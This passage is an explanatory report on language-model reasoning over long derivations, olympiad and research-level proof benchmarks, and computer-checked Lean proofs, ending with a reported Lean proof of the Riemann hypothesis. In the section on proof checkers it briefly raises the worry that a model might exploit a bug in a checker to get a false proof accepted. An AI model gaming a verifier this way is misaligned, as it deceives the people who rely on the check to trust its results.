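4. S₆ = S₄ − S₂ = 1
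5. S₇ = S₂ + S₅ = 8

Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. Under pⁿ, a model that completes 5 steps 63% of the time would complete 95 only about 0.02% of the time. The average declines more slowly than this because it combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard operations. Accuracy was 35 points higher on procedures with only addition or only subtraction than on those with only multiplication or only division. Some mistakes also don't affect the answer. In the example, S₇ doesn't depend on S₆, so a model could get S₆ wrong and still answer 8.

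For ten models that usually wrote out their steps, Panda and colleagues checked each step against the model's own earlier values. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on the shortest procedures to 28% on the longest. But a constant accuracy of 96% per step would give almost the same decline, from 89% to 25%, so these figures are not evidence that models became less accurate as they went on. Miscalculation was the most common first error at every length, but the share of first errors that came from losing track, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3%.

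Some of the fall in accuracy came from responses with no readable answer, rather than from errors in calculation. These responses made up 43% of the wrong results on the longest procedures. The prompt may have contributed, because it included instructions both to show every step and to output only the answer.

The strongest models made very few mistakes in the steps they wrote. DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of 2,000 of the easier procedures, which had inputs between 0 and 1. These procedures averaged 50 steps, which implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step, similar to GPT-5's on the adding task.

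### Length and difficulty

These experiments show that length alone can lower accuracy. Sinha and colleagues gave models tasks that repeated the same easy step, and the models still failed as the tasks got longer. In Panda and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from about 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest even when every value in the calculation stayed below 100, so large numbers were not the only cause.

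The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty unless the steps are alike, because accuracy falls faster with some kinds of steps than with others. Models that showed their work had 32% accuracy when each step used only the value from the last one, but 22% when procedures of the same lengths used values from up to seven steps back.

Other tests from 2026 report low limits for newer models, but most of them change more than length:

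- Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, tested eight reasoning models on logical deductions written in Prolog, a programming language. All of them fell to chance as the deductions deepened, most beyond a depth of 10. But the hardest case, with a depth of 22, also had a prompt of 62,000 tokens, so the models may have had trouble finding the relevant rules.
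- Monti et al. (2026), in *SokoBench*, used simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Performance declined once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Access to planning software brought only modest improvements, so part of the difficulty may lie in counting and in keeping track of positions.
- *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can do each step separately, but a full solution takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

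GPT-5.2's score is striking for a model that solved 99% of the 2025 AIME. However, the score reflects planning as well as execution, because LongCoT requires models to work out for themselves how the steps depend on one another.

### Repairing mistakes

A model can make a mistake in a long derivation and still reach the right answer if it corrects the mistake. Shojaee and colleagues looked for such corrections by checking every complete solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought. On puzzles of moderate size, the model tended to try wrong solutions first and find a correct one later. On small puzzles, it often found the correct solution early and then produced wrong ones. Beyond the point of collapse, it found no correct solutions and often kept returning to an early wrong one.

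Models seldom corrected themselves after giving an answer. When Panda and colleagues accepted a correct answer anywhere in a response, instead of grading only the first answer, average accuracy rose by just 0.03 percentage points. Telling models to verify their answers did not fully prevent the extra mistakes that Sinha and colleagues had observed.

How well a model recovers from mistakes is partly separate from how well it avoids them. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on chains of tasks with checkable results. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models recovered well even though they could not complete especially long chains.

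### Why wrong answers are often long

Wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought than right ones. This can happen because hard problems take more reasoning and are missed more often, even if the extra reasoning doesn't cause mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 easy problems in 1,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 5,000 tokens each and gets 40 right. Its wrong answers average about 4,700 tokens and its right answers about 2,200, even though right and wrong answers are the same length within each group.

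Comparing several answers to the same question removes most of this effect. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did so and found that models got easy questions right at almost any length and the hardest ones wrong at any length. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and lower for much shorter or longer answers. This does not prove that extra length causes errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more while trying to recover. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), several models wrote extremely long incorrect proofs, one of them 2,045 lines, possibly because they were stuck.

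Changing a derivation's length directly is a better test of whether length affects accuracy. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) altered a model's internal activity while it wrote, so that it finished earlier or later. Moderate adjustments to length changed accuracy by only about 1%. Stronger ones made the model repeat itself in loops.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a similar result on MATH for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 74.5% with solutions that averaged 2,505 tokens. When its solutions were lengthened, it scored 75.0% at 2,927 tokens and 73.9% at 4,244. The trained model was also 7 to 14 points more accurate than the best result researchers could get at the same length without this training. Longer solutions therefore account for only part of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

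### Token limits and larger budgets

Token limits also link length to error, because responses cut off at the limit are long and usually get no credit. Harder problems produce more of them.

Testers differ in how they handle answers cut off by the token limit. Suppose a model finishes 80 of 100 problems, gets 76 of them right and runs out of tokens on the other 20. Its score is 76% if unfinished answers count as wrong and 95% if they are left out. The lower figure may understate what the model could do with more tokens, while the higher one excludes problems that were probably among the hardest. Islam and colleagues left unfinished answers out of the scores in their test of logical chains and reported them separately. Panda and colleagues ran the model again with the longest output it supported.

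A larger budget helps most if a model already has a workable plan and needs time to carry it out. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, measured this on 57 olympiad problems that required proofs. They gave models a sketch of a solution in at most 25 words and let them criticise and revise their work. Each model made three attempts per problem, 171 in all:

| Model | Proofs completed within 200,000 tokens | Within 1.6 million tokens |
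|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 168 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 113 | 153 |

GPT-5.5 could nearly always turn a sketch into a proof within the smaller budget, while Opus 4.8 often needed more. Without a sketch, a model must first find a plan. Hasan and colleagues divide an attempt into blocks of 200,000 tokens. If p(k) is the probability that the model first finds a plan in block k, and ε(m) the probability that it can complete a plan within m blocks, then its chance of success within K blocks is

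s(K) = p(1)ε(K) + p(2)ε(K − 1) + … + p(K)ε(1).

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a plan in each block, and can complete a plan within one block 60% of the time and within two blocks 90% of the time. A single attempt of two blocks succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 28%. With two separate attempts of one block each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88² ≈ 23%, which is lower because neither attempt can finish a plan that takes two blocks. If the model could always complete a plan in the block where it found it, the two approaches would be equally likely to succeed.

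The models' unaided attempts roughly fitted this account. When an attempt had not yet succeeded, Opus 4.8 did better on average if given another block to continue than if it started again, while GPT-5.5 did better starting again.

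## Olympiad proofs and research problems, 2025 to December 2026

Olympiad graders and journal referees judge the whole argument, not only the final answer, which is all that benchmarks such as MATH and AIME compare. Models also improved quickly by this stricter standard. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A year later, models from two Chinese companies scored 42. In October 2026, the best of five systems solved nine of ten unpublished research problems within 24 hours, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. But these are the best results on record, and a model's chance of solving a given problem in a single attempt is often much lower.

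### A correct answer and a correct proof

Suppose a solver must find the largest number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of 5 points on its edge. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, so the solver might guess that the number doubles each time and answer 16, which is correct. But for six points the doubling rule gives 32, and the true maximum is 31. The formula for n points is 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4), which matches the doubling rule only up to n = 5.

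A final-answer test would give the guess full credit, as final-answer grading did for some of Minerva's unsound solutions in 2022. A proof grader would give it little or none, because the solution doesn't show why the number should double. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guesses rarely succeed, but a solver can find the right number from a pattern or an unproved assumption.

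The IMO has six problems worth 7 points each, and people grade the written solutions. If a problem asks for all numbers with some property, a complete solution must prove that the listed numbers have it and that no others do. A contestant who lists the right numbers but doesn't prove that there are no others loses points, often most of them.

### From AIME to the 2025 olympiad

Epoch AI put problems from the 2025 AIME, USAMO (the proof-based US national olympiad) and IMO on one difficulty scale. The scale combines ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company, with those of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team.

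| Rating | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME questions 1 to 13 | several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME questions 14 and 15 | 69%, by GPT-5 |
| 7 | easier USAMO and IMO problems | at least one model solved each |
| 8 | harder USAMO and IMO problems | unreleased models solved both from the IMO, and xAI reported solving both from the USAMO |
| 9 | hardest USAMO and IMO problems | no solutions |

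GPT-5's 69% represents 11 successes in 16 attempts, with four attempts at each of only four problems. GPT-5 solved every problem at least once, so its weakness was reliability. The pattern was similar on 15 harder problems from HMMT, a student-run contest, where GPT-5 was right in 78% of attempts and solved all but one problem at least once. GPT-5.2 later closed most of this reliability gap on AIME.

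Repeated attempts did not help on the problems rated hardest. On the USAMO problem rated 9, OpenAI's o3-mini earned the highest score, half a point out of 7, for a largely incomplete solution. At the IMO, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models solved the five problems rated 7 or 8, for 35 points, but missed the combinatorics problem, which was rated 9.

Those scores also overstated what the public could use at the time. Google released a variant of its olympiad model, Deep Think, and reported that it scored 61% on the 2025 IMO problems, compared with 83% for the original. Epoch AI gave the public version ten attempts at each of two 2024 IMO problems, rated 8 and 9, and all 20 attempts failed. Ten failures on a problem make a success rate above about 25% unlikely, but do not rule out a lower one.

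### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social network company RedNote, scored all 42 points. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was the lightest of three versions and still in beta. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its own system, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

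RedNote states that the rules prohibited human help during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, which rules out the use of published solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

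The same article reports an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and wrote on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. This is weaker evidence than a score from the IMO's graders, but if it is accurate, at least six developers had models that could solve the whole paper, one year after the best models had missed a problem.

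If a model has the same chance p of solving each of an Olympiad paper's six problems independently, its chance of a perfect paper is p⁶, which is 53% for p = 0.9 and 26% for p = 0.8. With several companies taking part, one of their models could therefore get a perfect score without being very reliable. A perfect score is compatible with a success rate as low as about 61% per problem, at which a model would still solve all six about 5% of the time.

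### First Proof

Olympiad problems resemble those of earlier years, so students can train for them. Research problems are less predictable, but published ones may be in a model's training data. *First Proof* (2026) describes a test designed to avoid this. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released ten statements that had come up in their own work and posted the proofs only in encrypted form. The test covers the last stage of research, finding a proof after someone has chosen the question and the concepts.

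The first batch was an experiment, without enforced rules or official grades. The organisers then designed a second batch as a formal benchmark, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), and a third followed in October:

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human solutions | up to 5 pages | up to 8 pages | up to 12 pages |
| Time allowed | one week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
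| Official grading | none | expert referees | expert referees, with penalties for wrong proofs |
| Best result | not graded | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that in June the organisers ran the systems themselves and the referees met at Harvard for two days to judge the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, the standard journals call "accept with minor revisions". The top score is six or seven because some proofs were borderline. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who had worked on one of the four systems, reports that a technical failure left 39 submissions instead of 40 and that at least two specialists reviewed each one.

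*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. The winning system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same ChatGPT model but could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. This probably explains its lead, although a difference of about two problems out of ten could be due to chance. The system Nature ranked second, from the University of California, Los Angeles, was also built around ChatGPT.

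The systems were good at finding obscure results in the literature and at persistently trying standard techniques. One system carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious. According to an analysis by the ETH team, some of the problems that no system solved needed a clever idea that the models never found. On others, the models had a sound approach but did not complete the details. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, quotes the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, who doubted that these unsolved problems were necessarily harder and suspected that they were further from published work. Williams was also surprised by how poorly the solutions cited their sources. Some repeated passages from earlier papers word for word without citing them.

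### Penalties for wrong proofs

A wrong proof wastes the time of whoever checks it, and the third batch took account of this. Referees gave each solution a score between −1 and 1. A system got zero for correctness if it left a problem blank or acknowledged that its solution was only partial, and could get a negative score for a wrong proof. If the penalty is a full point and the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

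p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1,

so submitting a proof pays off only when p is above 50%. With a penalty of half a point, the threshold falls to one third. The best strategy therefore depends on whether a system can tell how likely its proof is to be right, which GPT-2 and PaLM could not do for their answers.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Siege three, while Humanize, the only system described as open-weight, solved none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted no proof for five problems, so three of its five submissions were correct. A user who has to check every proof might prefer it to a system that solved four problems and submitted six wrong proofs.

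With only ten problems, GPT-6 Astra's score of seven has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so the difference between seven and nine does not show which system is better. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The best score rose from six or seven to nine even though the organisers allowed longer human solutions, which suggests real progress but does not show how much.

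Many developers cannot afford panels of referees and use language models as graders instead. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test of another system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems, in which a second model compared the results with the published answers. The paper notes that these grades are based on comparing statements, not reviewing proofs, so they are not comparable with the referees' scores. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referee reports from the second batch to test automatic graders. Its method first checks whether a proof addresses the assigned problem, because models sometimes prove something else.

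### How research proofs go wrong

The mathematicians who set the first batch wrote a report on each problem and the models' attempts to solve it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses these reports to identify four kinds of error, all of which can occur in a proof that looks finished.

One failure is citing invented sources. On a problem in algebraic topology, models attributed nonexistent lemmas to a real group of authors, and at least one attempt seems to have relied on a fictitious paper. A reader can detect this by looking up the reference.

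A false claim presented as common knowledge is harder to detect. One problem concerns a random field, a quantity that varies randomly from point to point in three-dimensional space. The model had to decide whether shifting the field by a smooth function leaves its probability distribution equivalent to the original, meaning that both agree on which events have probability zero. The two distributions are in fact mutually singular. They can always be told apart, just as the long-run share of heads distinguishes endless tosses of a fair coin from those of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The model instead wrote that the field's distribution was equivalent to a simpler, Gaussian one and called this "a fundamental result". It gave no reference to check, and every later step leading to its wrong answer was valid.

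Models also replaced a problem with an easier one. One task was to find a random process that settles into a given distribution, without building that distribution into the process's rules. The model used Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method whose rules use the distribution directly. In other attempts, it substituted a related, better-known family of polynomials without mentioning the change.

The fourth error is to solve each part of a problem without showing that the parts fit together. In a geometry problem, the model correctly showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but it never checked that these adjustments agreed where they overlapped, so it had no proof for the whole surface. This resembles the failures on linked problems, except that here the model did not identify the need to connect the parts.

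Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in First Proof, for three of the problems. All eight were wrong. An automatic search confirmed 16 of their 22 references, and none of the other six was definitely invented. But every proof relied on at least one important claim that it did not justify. A program that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and had a language model judge them found this fault in four of the eight proofs, with no false alarms. It missed cases in which Gemini applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, because those passages contained no such phrases. Eight proofs are too few to show how common each error is, especially as the three problems were chosen for containing the first two kinds of error. But they do show that giving a model access to the literature would not prevent every error.

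### Solved once and solved reliably

FrontierMath, unlike First Proof, has answers that a program can check, so testers can run many attempts. By October 2025 models had solved 57% of its problems at least once, according to Epoch AI, which estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70%. The 57% combines successes from different models and runs, so no single model would have scored that much on one attempt. It also predates the 2026 corrections, so some problems may have been impossible to get right because their original answers were wrong.

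The gap between the best results and the typical one is wider for open problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them, and solved fewer completely if some of the 372 were only partial results. That is remarkable for problems mathematicians had left open, but the model was still unlikely to solve any particular problem chosen in advance.

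OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those three are 0.4% of the total, but more may contain errors, since specialists need far longer than a day to read hundreds of research papers. The amount of work to check is growing elsewhere too. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

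### Computer-checked proof

Mathematicians can write a theorem's statement and its proof in Lean, the language that FrontierMath Erdős uses. Lean's kernel, a small checking program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

Automatic proof checking makes an unreliable model more useful. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 5% of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, but around 95 of the attempts will be wrong. A computer can discard the wrong proofs, so the low success rate adds computing time instead of requiring a specialist to read every attempt.

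About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers were not among them. But code that passes the checker does not necessarily prove the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although no one could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

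Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

Just reading a theorem's statement can be a large task. Axiom Math's system produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

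The proof checker can also have bugs. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. People worried that a model might exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted, though Breitner had not seen a model do so without being asked. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

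Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error. A second version, con-ron, therefore uses a different programming language and compiler, so that a false proof would have to get past both versions.

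### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum is finite, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average density, and many theorems in number theory were proved on the assumption that the hypothesis is true.

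On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

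1. The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and specialists had reviewed it long before.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had run it.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 175,187 files and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one of the independent checkers checked all of it in less than 28 minutes.

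The release also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. The statements of these theorems were new and had to be read with more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives an example where the truth of a theorem depends on one symbol. The theorem is about zeros with real part strictly greater than 0. Some Dirichlet L-functions contain a factor such as 1 − 2⁻ˢ, which is zero at s = 2πik/ln 2 for every whole number k. These zeros all have real part 0, so the theorem would be false if its condition were "0 or greater".

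Nobody could have relied on a model to write a proof of this length without a checker. If each line had a 99.99% chance of being right, the accuracy per step that GPT-5 reached on simple additions, 17 million lines would contain about 1,700 errors. To have an even chance of writing the whole proof without an error, the model would have to average no more than one error in about 25 million lines. With a checker, the model does not need such accuracy, because it can retry the steps that the checker rejects.

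It does not make the proof understandable. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but they have not yet extracted the ideas that explain why.

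One success on a famous problem also doesn't establish a success rate. An earlier attempt to have Claude resolve the Riemann hypothesis failed, although it led to a new partial result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Two of the company's mathematicians examined that result by hand, and Claude helped produce a Lean version of it.
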